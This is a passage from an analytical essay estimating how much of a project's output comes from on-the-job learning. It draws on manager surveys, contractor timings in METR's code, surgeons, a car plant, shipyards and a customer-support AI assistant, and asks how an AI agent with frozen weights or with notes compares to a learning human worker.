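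These surveys deserve little weight as measurements of ramp-up time, but they do show that managers consistently believe complex jobs take longer and outsiders take longer than insiders. Six or eight months is within the range that Zhou and Mockus found in actual records, from a few months on a small project to a year on a large one. Patel and Amodei both treat six months as typical for an employee, but the records suggest that ramp-up time depends mostly on the size of the project.

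## How far earlier experience substitutes for time in the job

An AI agent starts a project with broad knowledge of the trade but no time in the job. Many of the installers, call-centre agents and fruit pickers whose output rose quickly were probably new to the work as well as to the employer, so their learning curves are a poor guide to the AI agent's situation. The AI agent is more like an expert newcomer, such as the developer with ten years' experience on her first morning at the insurance company. How far below the plateau she starts depends on how much of her experience is useful there.

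### What Danish managers expect of experienced hires

The broadest evidence comes from *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience* (Caplin, Lee and colleagues, 2022; forthcoming in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*), which reports a survey of managers and owners at 2,747 Danish firms that began in November 2020. Of the 15,000 firms invited, all with at least five employees, 18% answered in full. Respondents answered for their firm's most common occupation among staff aged 35 or older. These occupations ranged from unskilled manual work to jobs that require a high level of knowledge, but few were very senior or specialised.

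The survey's questions were about time because managers often know when somebody is "up to speed", even in jobs where nobody can count output. Each manager said whether a new hire with no experience of the occupation or the industry would be close to maximum productivity after a year or still have substantially more to gain. Managers who chose the second answer gave the number of years the hire would need. They then said how long hires with various amounts of relevant experience would need to reach the same level.

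About half of the firms said one year was enough for a complete novice, and a tenth said five years or more. The average was 2.2 years overall, 1.5 for unskilled manual work and 2.9 for jobs that require a lot of knowledge. But the type of occupation explained only about 6% of the differences between firms, so firms that employ the same kind of worker often gave very different answers.

Relevant experience shortened these times a great deal in some jobs and much less in others. The table gives the average number of years a new hire would need in the firm.

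| Relevant experience elsewhere | All jobs | Jobs where a novice needs one year | Jobs where a novice needs five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| 1–2 years | 1.6 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| 3–4 years | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 5–9 years | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 years or more | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

In the jobs that take longest to learn, experience elsewhere is at first almost as good as time in the firm, since three or four years of it shorten the learning period there by 3.2 years. In jobs that novices learn in a year, the first year of experience elsewhere saves only about seven weeks. As a result, experts need between half a year and 1.1 years to learn the job in every group, while novices need from one year to about six.

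Experts still need some time to ramp up, presumably to learn things that nobody can learn outside the firm. Further experience shortens this time only slightly: hires with ten or more years need about five weeks less on average than hires with five to nine. This weakens Amodei's argument that a model's breadth of training might be enough alone. An agent that knew as much as a thousand experts would still have to learn how the particular firm works, though perhaps much faster than a person would.

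The half-year figure is imprecise because managers could answer only in whole years, as the 2026 appendix by Caplin and colleagues shows. In the one-year jobs, they could choose only zero or one for an experienced hire. An average of 0.5 therefore means that about half of these firms expected an expert to be fully productive at once, and the rest expected the expert to take as long as a novice. Managers could not answer three weeks or three months, the periods that matter most on a project.

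### From years to starting productivity

The managers did not say how productive anybody would be on arrival. Caplin and colleagues worked this out with a model in which productivity grows at a constant yearly rate until it reaches the plateau:

ln P = −R · t

P is productivity as a fraction of the plateau, t is the number of years left until the plateau, and R is the growth rate. Separate estimates of R for four groups of jobs range from 7.6% to 12% a year. In the group with the slowest growth, a novice is 5.9 years from the plateau, so ln P is −0.076 × 5.9, or −0.45, and P is 0.64. An expert in the same group is 1.1 years from the plateau and starts at 0.92.

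| Time a novice needs | Share of firms | R (per year) | Novice's starting productivity | Starting productivity with ten or more years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 49% | 12.0% | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 2 years | 14% | 11.3% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 3–4 years | 27% | 10.1% | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 5 years or more | 10% | 7.6% | 0.64 | 0.92 |

If these figures were right, an agent comparable to an expert newcomer would fall short of a person's output by at most 8%, even if it never improved.

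However, the values of R come from wages, and the way R is calculated makes them low. Managers said that in the slowest jobs they would typically pay a novice 77% of a fully productive worker's wage, and someone with ten years' experience the full wage from the first day. Yet they expected the experienced hire to need another year or so to become fully productive. Firms evidently pay experienced hires more than their work is worth at first and make up for it later.

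The model allows for this by requiring pay and output, each measured as a fraction of its own maximum, to balance over the time a worker is likely to stay. How far starting pay exceeds starting output can't be determined from the wages, so Caplin and colleagues used 7%, the smallest value that could explain why experts get full pay. They note that a larger value would mean a higher R and lower productivity on arrival.

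For experts, the model's result follows almost directly from that 7%. If an expert gets full pay, and pay starts 7% above output, then output starts at 1/1.07, or 93% of the plateau. If Caplin and colleagues had chosen 20%, the same calculation would give 83%. It is therefore safer to treat 92% to 94% as the highest plausible value than as a best estimate.

Other assumptions push the result in the same direction. The model gives experts and novices the same yearly growth rate, but an expert's remaining learning may be unusually fast, because so much of it is finding out where things are. The model also measures experts against the level that a novice eventually reaches, which Caplin and colleagues think is realistic for the fairly simple jobs in their survey. In the developer's job, somebody with ten years' experience might pass that level within months and keep improving, so she would start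 further below her own plateau than below the novice's.

Output records also suggest that R is too low. At a rate of 12% a year, output would rise by about 13% in the first year, but Shaw and Lazear report a 53% rise for windshield installers. Caplin and colleagues checked their survey against official Danish records, and new hires' relative pay matched closely. This is a good reason to trust what managers said about pay, but it does not test the productivity estimates derived from the model.

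Even with its low values of R, the model shows that much of the output lost when a firm replaces someone is not reflected in wages. If a firm in the slowest group replaces an employee of five years' standing with someone who has five years' experience elsewhere, the model predicts that output will initially fall by 15%. An estimate based on wages alone would be 5.5%.

### Four repairs in METR's own code

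Kwa and colleagues' comparison of maintainers and outside contractors implies a far lower starting productivity. They made six tasks from five recent issues by splitting one in two, but they have times from both groups for only four of the tasks.

| Task | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Extra minutes | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a missing-file error | 5 | 81 | 16 | 76 | 1 |
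| Correct a statistical procedure | 20 | 113 | 6 | 93 | 0.25 |
| One half of the issue they split | 5 | 69 | 14 | 64 | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 | 93 | 19 | 88 | 0.75 |

The maintainers took 35 minutes in total and the contractors 356, about ten times as long, though the contractor on the third task worked on a slightly different version of it. That puts a newcomer's starting productivity at roughly 0.1 of a maintainer's, and accounting for the contractors' lower scores would reduce it further.

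The contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer on every task, and 80 minutes longer on average, even though the ratios between their times varied widely. This would happen if an outsider needed a little over an hour to find their way around the code, whatever the task, and then worked at nearly normal speed. The ratios would then be enormous mainly because the repairs were so small.

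These two readings give very different predictions for longer work. The maintainer took 235 minutes on one of the tasks with no recorded contractor time. If outsiders always need ten times as long, a contractor would have needed about 40 hours. If they need 80 extra minutes, a contractor would have needed a little over five hours, and their productivity would have been 0.75 times the maintainer's. We can't tell from Kwa and colleagues' figures which is right, because three of the four maintainer times are five minutes. The truth is probably in between, since a longer task usually involves more unfamiliar code.

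Part of the gap also comes from missing general knowledge, which an agent would probably have. The contractors were skilled professionals, but some did not know the tools and methods used in this repository. They asked, for example, what DVC is (a program that tracks data files) and what bootstrapping means (a standard statistical technique). Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 attempts by skilled people at METR's other tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

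The AI models that attempted the same issues had nearly the opposite weakness. They consistently knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. In about 30 attempts, none of them fully completed a task that took a maintainer five minutes, which was to add comments to ten files. Their success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict and much lower than the maintainers' times would predict. This suggests that the models performed more like outsiders than staff, though the sample was small and included only models from 2024.

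### Why the two results are so far apart

An expert newcomer starts at more than 0.9 in the Danish model and at about 0.1 in the stopwatch measurements. Some of this difference comes from the choice of tasks. A maintainer can fix a missing-file error in five minutes because the task is mostly knowing where to look, and the maintainer already knows. An experienced carpenter who changes employers has to learn where the timber is and how the foreman likes things done, but can still use everything he or she knows about working with wood.

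The contractors and managers were also considering different periods. The contractors' times cover their first hour or two, while the managers were thinking in years, so both could be right about the same person. Suppose an expert starts at 0.1 and closes the gap with a time constant of two weeks. Over the first year, she loses 1.8 weeks' work. Someone who starts at 0.93 and improves steadily for 0.7 years loses 1.3 weeks, and a manager looking back over the year could hardly notice the difference.

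On a four-week project, however, learning accounts for 84% of the output of the person who starts at 0.1 and less than 1% of the output of the person who starts at 0.93. Yearly judgements are therefore of little use for estimating the handicap on a short project, because nearly all the relevant learning may happen before a manager would assess it.

Managers also see finished work rather than timings, and that work includes any help from colleagues. They may give newcomers easier jobs at first. Much of a working week is spent in meetings or waiting, where a newcomer is not much slower than anyone else. The contractors' times, by contrast, cover almost only the part of the work where familiarity helps most.

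### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Neither comparison includes the same person in both a familiar and an unfamiliar workplace, but data on heart surgeons in Pennsylvania do, because many operated at more than one hospital during the same months. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, analysed more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations that 203 surgeons performed at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons divided their time between hospitals, while the nurses, technicians and anaesthetists mostly worked at only one.

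Huckman and Pisano measured performance by the share of patients who died in hospital, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. Allowing for the general quality of each surgeon and hospital, they looked at whether a surgeon's results at one hospital depended on how many bypass operations the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, both there and elsewhere.

Only practice at the same hospital made a clear difference. A one-standard-deviation increase in a surgeon's operations there was associated with a death rate 0.34 percentage points lower, compared with an average predicted rate of 1.8%. The corresponding figure for operations at other hospitals was 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

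Practice at the same hospital may help a surgeon more than practice elsewhere because the surgeon and the team get to know each other. Huckman and Pisano cite research showing that well-practised surgical teams can operate with very little talk. Another possible explanation is that a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients can demand its best nurses. When Huckman and Pisano controlled for each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations, practice at the same hospital still mattered, but its advantage over practice elsewhere was no longer statistically significant. They also could not tell whether surgeons had learned to work with a team or had suited it from the start.

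Concentrating on one hospital had a modest benefit. Huckman and Pisano estimated that a surgeon with a typical death rate of 3% who did 60% of operations at one hospital would lower that rate by about 0.32 percentage points by moving the rest there. For a surgeon who already did 90% there, the gain would be 0.08 points. These differences matter to patients, but they are tiny compared with the difference between a trained heart surgeon and an untrained one. Most of the skill moves with the surgeon, although the extra benefit of recent practice seems not to carry over to other hospitals.

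In the published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Huckman and Pisano relate this result to freelancers, whose position is much like that of METR's contractors. But they measured deaths, not time, so their figures would not show whether a surgeon in an unfamiliar operating theatre achieved almost the same results more slowly.

*Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* compares surgeons' experience with a new operation to their experience with related ones, using data on 71 heart and chest surgeons and more than 6,500 procedures in the ten years after the operation was introduced. Experience with the new operation improved performance more, but it was also more specific to the hospital where the surgeon had gained it. This fits the Danish managers' answers. General competence in a field carries over well, but the last part of a worker's skill depends on particular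 people, equipment and routines. An agent's training gives it a great deal of general competence but none of the skill that is specific to a workplace.

### A range for expert newcomers

No study has directly measured experts' starting productivity across ordinary jobs, so any figure is partly a judgement. The Danish model suggests an upper limit of about 0.9. Output records are a rough guide to the lower limit. Most groups of new workers in those records started between about 0.4 and 0.8. An expert should do better than a novice in the same job, although experts also tend to work in more complicated jobs. A range of 0.5 to 0.9 therefore seems reasonable for an expert's first days in most jobs.

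Starting productivity could fall well below this range for work that consists of many small tasks in an unfamiliar system. If each task takes an outsider 80 minutes longer than an insider, as it did in METR's repository, the outsider starts at 0.2 of the insider's productivity on tasks that take the insider 20 minutes, 0.6 on two-hour tasks and 0.86 on full-day tasks.

At the insurance company, a colleague who knows the system finishes ten jobs in a 40-hour week, or one every four hours. If each job took the developer 80 minutes longer, she would finish between seven and eight in her first week. To start at four a week, as in the example, she would have to take six hours longer than her colleague on each job. That could happen in an old and badly documented system, but it is a pessimistic assumption for someone with her experience. If she started at a productivity of 0.75 instead of 0.4,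 the most her twin could lose by never learning would fall from 60% of her output to 25%.

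## Whether what is learned stays in people or in the organisation

On the developer's first morning, somebody at the insurance company already knows most of what she needs to learn. If the company had stored that knowledge in its tools, files and procedures, she could start closer to the plateau, and so could an agent that never learns on the job. Factories are a good place to look for this kind of storage because they can keep improving while their workers come and go.

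### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, described how the cost of an aircraft falls as a factory builds more of the same type. His rule, now called *Wright's law*, is usually written

C(n) = C(1) · n^(−b)

C(n) is the cost of the nth aircraft, often measured in hours of labour, and b sets the speed of learning. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), called the *progress ratio*. The curve has the same shape as the power law of individual practice, but n is the total number of aircraft the factory has made, regardless of which workers built them.

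The textbook progress ratio for aircraft is 80%, which makes b about 0.32. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) explains that the eighth aircraft then needs 80% as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. If the first takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000, the eighth 51,200 and the hundredth about 22,700. The hours per aircraft fall more between the first and the eighth than between the eighth and the hundredth.

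Ratios for other products vary widely. In 1984 Dutton and Thomas collected 108 progress ratios from 22 field studies. The most common value was 81% to 82%, but the ratios ranged from 55% to 107%, where a ratio above 100% means that costs rise with experience. At a ratio of 90%, the hundredth aircraft would need half as much labour as the first, and at 70% it would need less than a tenth.

A falling cost curve does not show where the learning happened. Costs may fall because workers get quicker, an engineer redesigns a part, or the company buys a better machine. At the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, output per hour rose by about 2% a year for 15 years without any new investment, so better machines cannot explain every such curve. Some of Horndal's workers must have left in that time, and the gains evidently survived their departure. Finding out where the knowledge was held would require studying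 a factory that changed its workers but kept the same equipment.

### A new shift at a car plant

Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used a year of records from an American car assembly plant, covering about 190,000 cars. For each car, the plant's computers logged several hundred operations, the time of each one and any defects. The manufacturer had just redesigned the car, rearranged the assembly line and put the workers into teams whose members rotated through related tasks, so everybody was making a new product in a new way. The equipment then stayed essentially the same all year.

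When regular production began in mid-August, the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the production year about 10. Each doubling of cumulative output cut defects by about 19%, which is close to the textbook figure for aircraft, although Wright measured cost, not quality. Inspectors separately examined 15 to 20 finished cars a day, and their scores also improved by about 70% in the first eight to ten weeks, so the workers had not simply stopped reporting problems.

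Seven weeks after regular production began, the plant added another shift, whose workers had spent one week watching the original workers at their stations. The new shift had slightly fewer defects per car than the original one from the start, and over the year its rate averaged 5% to 10% lower. If the plant's knowledge had been mostly with the original workers, the new shift's cars should have had about 70 defects each.

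Levitt and colleagues cannot rule out that the original workers explained everything during that week. But they point out that this would have meant passing on nearly two months of learning in about five days, and that even perfect teaching would only have made the shifts equal. Many of the new workers may also have been good at building cars already, since the plant had made the previous version for six years. But the original workers presumably had similar experience, and they had still started at 70.

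The pattern of defects also suggests that much of the trouble lay in the stations rather than the people working at them. About a fifth of the stations caused most of the defects. In a given week, nearly two thirds of the stations in the worst fifth on the original shift were also in the worst fifth on the new shift, when different people were doing the work. A badly placed tool, a poor batch of parts or a difficult task would have this effect.

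The plant had a simple way of moving knowledge out of people's heads. Each team had a whiteboard where workers wrote down problems. About every two weeks, managers visited the team and fixed what they could at a reasonable cost. Suppose a worker notices that a clip often breaks because the bracket behind it sits too low. Once an engineer has raised the bracket, the next worker doesn't need to know about the problem.

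Levitt and colleagues also used absences as a test. If particular workers held the knowledge, defects should have risen sharply when those workers were absent. The researchers compared defects and absences across the plant's seven departments for each shift and day. Defects rose only slightly with absences. They estimated that doubling the number of absent workers would raise defects by about 11%. If absences had stayed all year at the level of the plant's better weeks, the average defect rate would have been only about 1% lower.

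This test is weaker than it looks, because the workers rotated through their team's tasks, so when one was away, the others knew the job. Knowledge held only in people's heads could have survived an absence, as long as several people had it. The arrival of the new shift is better evidence, since it replaced everyone at once.

Another result is consistent with individual workers not changing much. A defect on one car tended to cause others on the cars behind it, perhaps because a worker who stopped to fix something had less time for the next car. Each defect led to about a tenth of a defect on the next car and had a measurable effect on at least the next 15. This effect did not shrink during the year, though we might expect workers who were becoming much more skilled to recover from mistakes more quickly.

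The plant did much less well when the product changed. It began making a second model 17 weeks after the first, when defects on the first had fallen by 85%. The second model shared the first one's basic structure, and the same people built it on the same line, yet its early defect rate was far higher than the first model's at the time and took four weeks to fall to the same level. A third model, a specialised version of the first, never caught up. In the last 12 weeks of the year it averaged about 16 defects per car, compared with about 8 for the other two. Its introduction also raised defects on the first model by almost 30% for a few weeks, probably because it took people's attention away from solving the first model's problems.

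The plant's knowledge passed easily to a new shift doing the same work, but only part of it carried over when the same workers started on a new model. The developer's project is more like the new model. The insurance company may have excellent records of how its old billing system works, and they would help her a great deal in her first weeks. But nobody has yet rebuilt that system, so the records can't include what she will learn by rebuilding it.

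The workers' learning still mattered. In the 2013 published version of the study, Levitt and colleagues say that workers retained little of the knowledge themselves but were an important conduit for it. Somebody had to notice the broken clips and write them on the whiteboard. An agent with frozen weights can do this too, provided it recognises the problem and has somewhere to write it down. But the plant also had managers who read the whiteboards and engineers who could change the line, and a project team may not have anyone who reads its documentation and fixes the problems recorded there.

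### How much organisations forget

If knowledge is stored securely in an organisation, it should still be there after a quiet period or a change of staff. Several studies have found that much of it disappears. They usually replace cumulative output in Wright's law with a stock of experience, K, that shrinks over time:

K(t) = λ · K(t−1) + q(t)

Here q(t) is output in period t, and λ is the *retention rate*, the fraction of the old stock that remains from one period to the next. If λ is 1, nothing is lost and K is cumulative output.

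The best-known case is the Liberty ship, a cargo ship that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) estimated that a yard kept about 75% of its stock of experience from one month to the next. Benkard (2000) studied Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a large airliner, and estimated retention at about 96% a month. The labour needed to build each plane had risen again after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania for a year and a half and found much faster losses, with stores keeping about 83% of their experience from one week to the next.

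The table shows what these rates would mean for a business that closed temporarily. The last column assumes an 80% progress ratio in every case so that the rates can be compared. The two figures for the car plant come from weekly and daily records.

| Study | Retention rate | Experience left after a month | Experience left after a year | Rise in unit cost (or defects) after a month's closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
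| Argote and colleagues, Liberty ships | 0.75 a month | 75% | 3% | 10% |
| Benkard, airliners | 0.96 a month | 96% | 61% | 1% |
| Darr and colleagues, pizza stores | 0.83 a week | 47% | Almost none | 27% |
| Levitt and colleagues, cars | 0.93 to 0.97 a week | 74% to 87% | 2% to 16% | 5% to 10% |

Under Wright's law, costs rise much less than experience falls. A shipyard that lost a quarter of its experience would need only about 10% more labour per ship.

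Forgetting also limits how much experience an organisation can accumulate while it stays open. If output is steady, its stock of experience stops growing when each month's losses equal each month's output, at K = q/(1 − λ). At the shipyards' rate, that is four months' output, so a yard that launched ten ships a month would never have more than 40 ships' worth of experience, even after building hundreds. At Benkard's rate the limit is 25 months' output, and for the pizza stores it is about six weeks' sales. An organisation like this would reach a plateau much as a person does, even though its members kept learning.

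These estimates are seriously doubtful, especially the one for ships. Peter Thompson found in 2001 that earlier studies had left out the yards' heavy wartime investment in new equipment, and that the yards had gained some of their speed by building worse ships. When he accounted for this, the estimated effect of learning fell by about half. That half should not be counted as learning, because a new crane helps a worker who never improves just as much as one who does.

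Thompson then studied forgetting in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007). He used records from the National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships each yard built. He reports rates of forgetting much lower than earlier estimates, and says they may well be zero. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship will look as if it has forgotten something when it has something new to learn. The car plant's later models had the same effect on its defect rate.

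The evidence of forgetting at the car plant is weak too. Adding forgetting to the model barely improved its fit, and the estimate of forgetting from the weekly records is within the margin of error of zero. Defects were most common on Mondays, which could be because people forgot a little over the weekend, but people might work badly on a Monday for other reasons. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a newer study, by the economist Morris Kleiner and colleagues, which also concluded that organisational forgetting reduces productivity less than economists had thought.

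When organisations forget, it matters whether people have left or those who stayed are out of practice. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two causes at ambulance companies. Both had sizeable effects, but staff turnover caused about twice as much forgetting as skill decay. Ambulance crews work away from their base, deal with a different emergency each time and have no assembly line for an engineer to adjust, so more of what they learn presumably stays with them.

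Turnover also seems to do harm in factories. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Employee Turnover Costs More Than You Think* reports a study that traced failures among 50 million mobile phones to where and when they were assembled. For each additional percentage point of workers who left in a given week, phones made at that time failed 0.74% to 0.79% more often. Phones from the weeks just after the monthly payday, when many people left, failed 10.2% more often than phones from the weeks with the lowest turnover. Lost knowledge may not be the whole explanation, since the remaining workers were perhaps also short-handed and distracted. Still, these increases are small next to the 70% fall in defects at the car plant, which suggests that phone factories too keep most of their knowledge outside individual workers.

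Unlike employees, agents with frozen weights do not get out of practice, and a company can keep using the same model for as long as it is available. An organisation staffed by agents would therefore lose little of the skill it began with. But it would lose what an agent found out during a job once the job ended, unless that had gone into a file, a tool or the work itself.

In the working-paper version of the pizza-store study, Epple, Argote and Darr (1995) report that knowledge passed between stores with the same owner but not between stores with different owners. All 36 stores were franchises of one corporation, so they presumably had the same manuals and recipes. If the useful knowledge had been in the manuals, every store should have benefited from it. People, such as an owner who visited several stores, seem to have carried it instead. Or owners with several stores may simply have been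 keener to share it between them, since they kept the profits. This evidence is closer to Patel's view of written notes than to Amodei's, even though running a pizza store is far easier to describe than software development.

### An assistant trained on past conversations

Manuals and whiteboards contain only what someone thought to write down, and, as Patel objected, employers often can't say what a good employee has learned. But some jobs produce a complete record of the work, and a machine may be able to find the useful practices in that record without anyone describing them.

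Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond tested this in *Generative AI at Work*, first published as a working paper in 2023. They studied support workers who answered technical questions by text chat for a large software company. The company introduced an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models and further trained on the company's past support conversations. The training data recorded whether each conversation had gone well and whether one of the company's best performers had handled it. During new conversations, the assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the workers could see the suggestions, and they were free to ignore them.

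According to *The Economics of Generative AI*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the data covered 5,179 support workers, about 1,300 of whom received the assistant. They got it at different times, so the researchers could compare each person's work before and after, and use colleagues who did not yet have it to account for other changes at the company. Apart from a small pilot, the company did not assign the assistant at random.

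ITIF's *Access to AI-Based Conversation Assistant Increased Customer Service Productivity* (2023), a summary by an American technology think tank, gives the average rise in problems solved per hour as 13.8%. The version of the study published in 2025 puts it at 15%. In the working paper, the least experienced and least skilled workers solved about 34% more problems an hour, while the most experienced and most skilled gained very little. The quality of the best workers' work fell slightly. We would expect this pattern if the assistant was mainly passing on what the best workers already did.

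The assistant had a large effect on the learning curve. New workers solved about two problems an hour with or without it. Those who had it from the beginning reached 2.5 an hour in about two months and were solving more than three after five months, while those who never had it took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Workers who got it several months into the job had been improving at the usual slow rate, then began to improve much faster. These groups consist of different people, and the company did not assign them at random, so this comparison is less reliable than the estimate of the average effect. The late starters strengthen the evidence, because their improvement sped up just when they got the assistant.

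These results support Amodei's side of the argument. The best workers' practice was in the transcripts, although presumably nobody had listed it. Training on the transcripts captured enough of it to save a newcomer six months or more, without the company having to ask its experts what they knew.

But the newcomers were people, and they kept learning. In their first weeks, those with the assistant solved no more problems than those without it, so the transcripts seem to have sped up their learning more than they raised their starting productivity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that when technical faults stopped the assistant from working, people who had been using it still handled conversations faster than they had before they got it. They had evidently learned from its suggestions instead of merely copying them.

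A worker who stayed at two problems an hour would therefore be 20% behind an unassisted colleague after eight to ten months, but at least a third behind an assisted one after five. Good records can increase the handicap of not learning if the worker's colleagues can learn from them and the worker cannot. An AI answering customers by itself might not need those first weeks, some of which people probably spend getting used to the job and to the suggestions. The study does not show how well such an AI would do, because a person decided what to send in every conversation.

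The developers used the transcripts to change the model's weights before the company introduced the assistant, rather than putting them in its context window as notes. The study is therefore evidence that an organisation's records contain a great deal of learned practice, and that occasional retraining can recover it. It does not show that a model with frozen weights could learn as much by reading the same transcripts, as Amodei expects an agent to do on its first day.

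Retraining also needs many examples. In the published version, the assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which an individual worker had seldom met but which appeared often enough in the company's records. It helped less with very common problems, because people already knew the answer, and with very rare ones, because it had too little to learn from. The insurance company probably has thousands of records of customers who disputed a bill, and a model trained on them might handle the next dispute as well as an experienced clerk. But the company will design its new way of recording refunds only once. The records of the six older systems would help with that design, but they contain no earlier attempts at it marked as good or bad.

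## Calculating how much of a project's output comes from learning

How much the developer's twin loses by never improving depends on three numbers: the productivity they both start with (s), the time constant of the developer's learning (τ), and the length of the project (T). If output at the plateau counts as 1, the developer's output after t weeks is

y(t) = 1 − (1 − s)·e^(−t/τ)

On the first morning t is zero, so she produces s. Curves of this kind are standard in industrial engineering. Peltokorpi and Jaber's *Potential Models of Group Learning in Production* describes a common version with two constants, the highest rate of production and τ. Adding s lets the worker start above zero.

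### From the curve to the share

At any moment the developer falls short of the plateau by (1 − s)·e^(−t/τ). Adding up this shortfall over the whole project, dividing by T and subtracting the result from 1 gives her average output:

Average output = 1 − (1 − s)·(τ/T)·(1 − e^(−T/τ))

The twin produces s throughout, so the part of the developer's output that comes from learning is

Share due to learning = 1 − s / average output

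The Danish employer survey implies that an expert newcomer starts at 0.93 of full productivity. Caplin and colleagues assumed constant percentage growth, which has no time constant, but a τ of 13 weeks is a reasonable substitute. It closes 86% of the gap in six months and 98% in a year, and managers expected experts to need between half a year and a little over a year. For a four-week project, e^(−4/13) is 0.735, so the average shortfall is 0.07 × 13/4 × (1 − 0.735), or 0.060. Average output is therefore 0.940, and about 1% of it comes from learning. The constant-percentage curve would give about half that.

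For a routine job with a starting productivity of 0.65 and the same time constant, average output is 0.699, and 7% of it comes from learning. Windshield installers on piece rates averaged 0.65 over their first month, but their fitted starting productivity was lower (s = 0.51, τ = 6 weeks), which gives a share of 21%. A newcomer who is nearly useless at first, as Patel says new hires are, might start at 0.2 with a τ of six weeks. Average output is then 0.416, and 52% of it comes from learning.

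| Worker | s | τ (weeks) | 1 week | 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert newcomer, employer survey | 0.93 | 13 | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Routine job, slow improvement | 0.65 | 13 | 2% | 7% | 17% | 23% |
| Windshield installer, piece rates | 0.51 | 6 | 7% | 21% | 36% | 43% |
| The developer | 0.40 | 5 | 12% | 32% | 49% | 55% |
| Newcomer nearly useless at first | 0.20 | 6 | 24% | 52% | 70% | 76% |

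If τ is six weeks and expert newcomers fall in the 0.5 to 0.9 range suggested earlier, learning accounts for 3% to 21% of a four-week project's output and 8% to 44% of a six-month project's.

### Why starting productivity matters most

When a project is short compared with the time constant, the formula is close to a simpler one:

Share due to learning ≈ (1 − s)/s × T/(2τ)

Halving the time constant at most doubles the share. Starting productivity, s, has a much larger effect because it determines both the gap the developer can close and the twin's output. The ratio (1 − s)/s is 4 for the nearly useless newcomer in the table, about fifty times the expert's 0.08.

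The exact shape of the curve matters less than either number. Firms surveyed by Oxford Economics described three shapes. Recruits from the same sector tended to learn quickly at first and then more slowly, graduates and people from other sectors learned at a steady rate, and people who had been out of work started slowly. The table compares these shapes on a project that lasts exactly as long as the ramp-up. (The quick learner follows the exponential curve and closes 95% of the gap by the end. The slow starter's gains grow with the square of time.)

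| Shape of the curve | s = 0.9 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick at first | 7% | 41% | 73% |
| Steady | 5% | 33% | 67% |
| Slow at first | 4% | 25% | 57% |

Changing the curve's shape multiplies the share by less than two, while moving from the first column to the last multiplies it by at least ten. The shape matters more when the plateau is unknown, which is why the exponential and power laws gave different shares (50% and 62%) for the clerk who checks claim forms.

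### The gap to a veteran

An employer who already has a veteran on the staff will want to compare the agent with the veteran instead of the developer. A veteran works at the plateau from the first day, so the twin's output is always lower by a fraction 1 − s, however long the project lasts. On a four-week project at the insurance company, a veteran would finish 40 jobs, the developer 23 and the twin 16. The twin is 60% behind the veteran but only 32% behind the developer. Over six months the two gaps are nearly equal, at 60% and 55%, because the developer has almost become a veteran.

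Published estimates of ramp-up losses mostly compare a newcomer with a veteran, as in the 127 hours that De Grip and colleagues calculated for each new call-centre agent. With the values fitted to that call centre (s = 0.56, τ = 17 weeks), a newcomer produces about 14% less than a veteran over the year. Somebody who never improved would produce 44% less than the veteran and 35% less than the newcomer. Learning can therefore contribute a large share of output even when the loss during ramp-up is modest.

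Other estimates include costs besides slow learning. Abdel-Hamid (1989), in *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, simulated a software project and found that these three factors could raise its cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60%. Much of that increase depends on people leaving and how quickly the firm replaces them. There seems to be no published estimate of the share of a project's output that comes from learning during it, so we calculated the shares given here ourselves.

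### What notes preserve

An agent that keeps notes should do better than the twin. Let k be the fraction of the developer's improvement that the agent has available at any time, whether from notes, files or its context window. Its output is then s + k·(y − s), and over the whole project it falls behind her by

Loss = (1 − k) × share due to learning

The twin has a k of 0, and an agent with a k of 1 keeps up with the developer. Over six months, notes that preserve half of what she learns would cut the loss from 55% to 27%, and notes that preserve 80% would cut it to 11%. An agent that reads quickly can have a k above 1 for a while. Greenblatt's estimate implies a k above 1 for most of the first month and about 0.6 over six months.

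One experiment allows a rough calculation of k. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Stratum*, had one of Anthropic's Claude models investigate eight real bugs in two small Python projects and write down what it found. A smaller Claude model then looked for the causes of the same bugs. It named the right file in 21 of 24 attempts with the notes, and in 6 of 24 when it could only search the code. The first model had found all eight causes. If the notes could at best have raised the score from 6 to 24, they preserved 15/18 of the possible gain, a k of 0.83. This is close to a best case, because the notes described the same bugs the second model had to diagnose, rather than the project in general.

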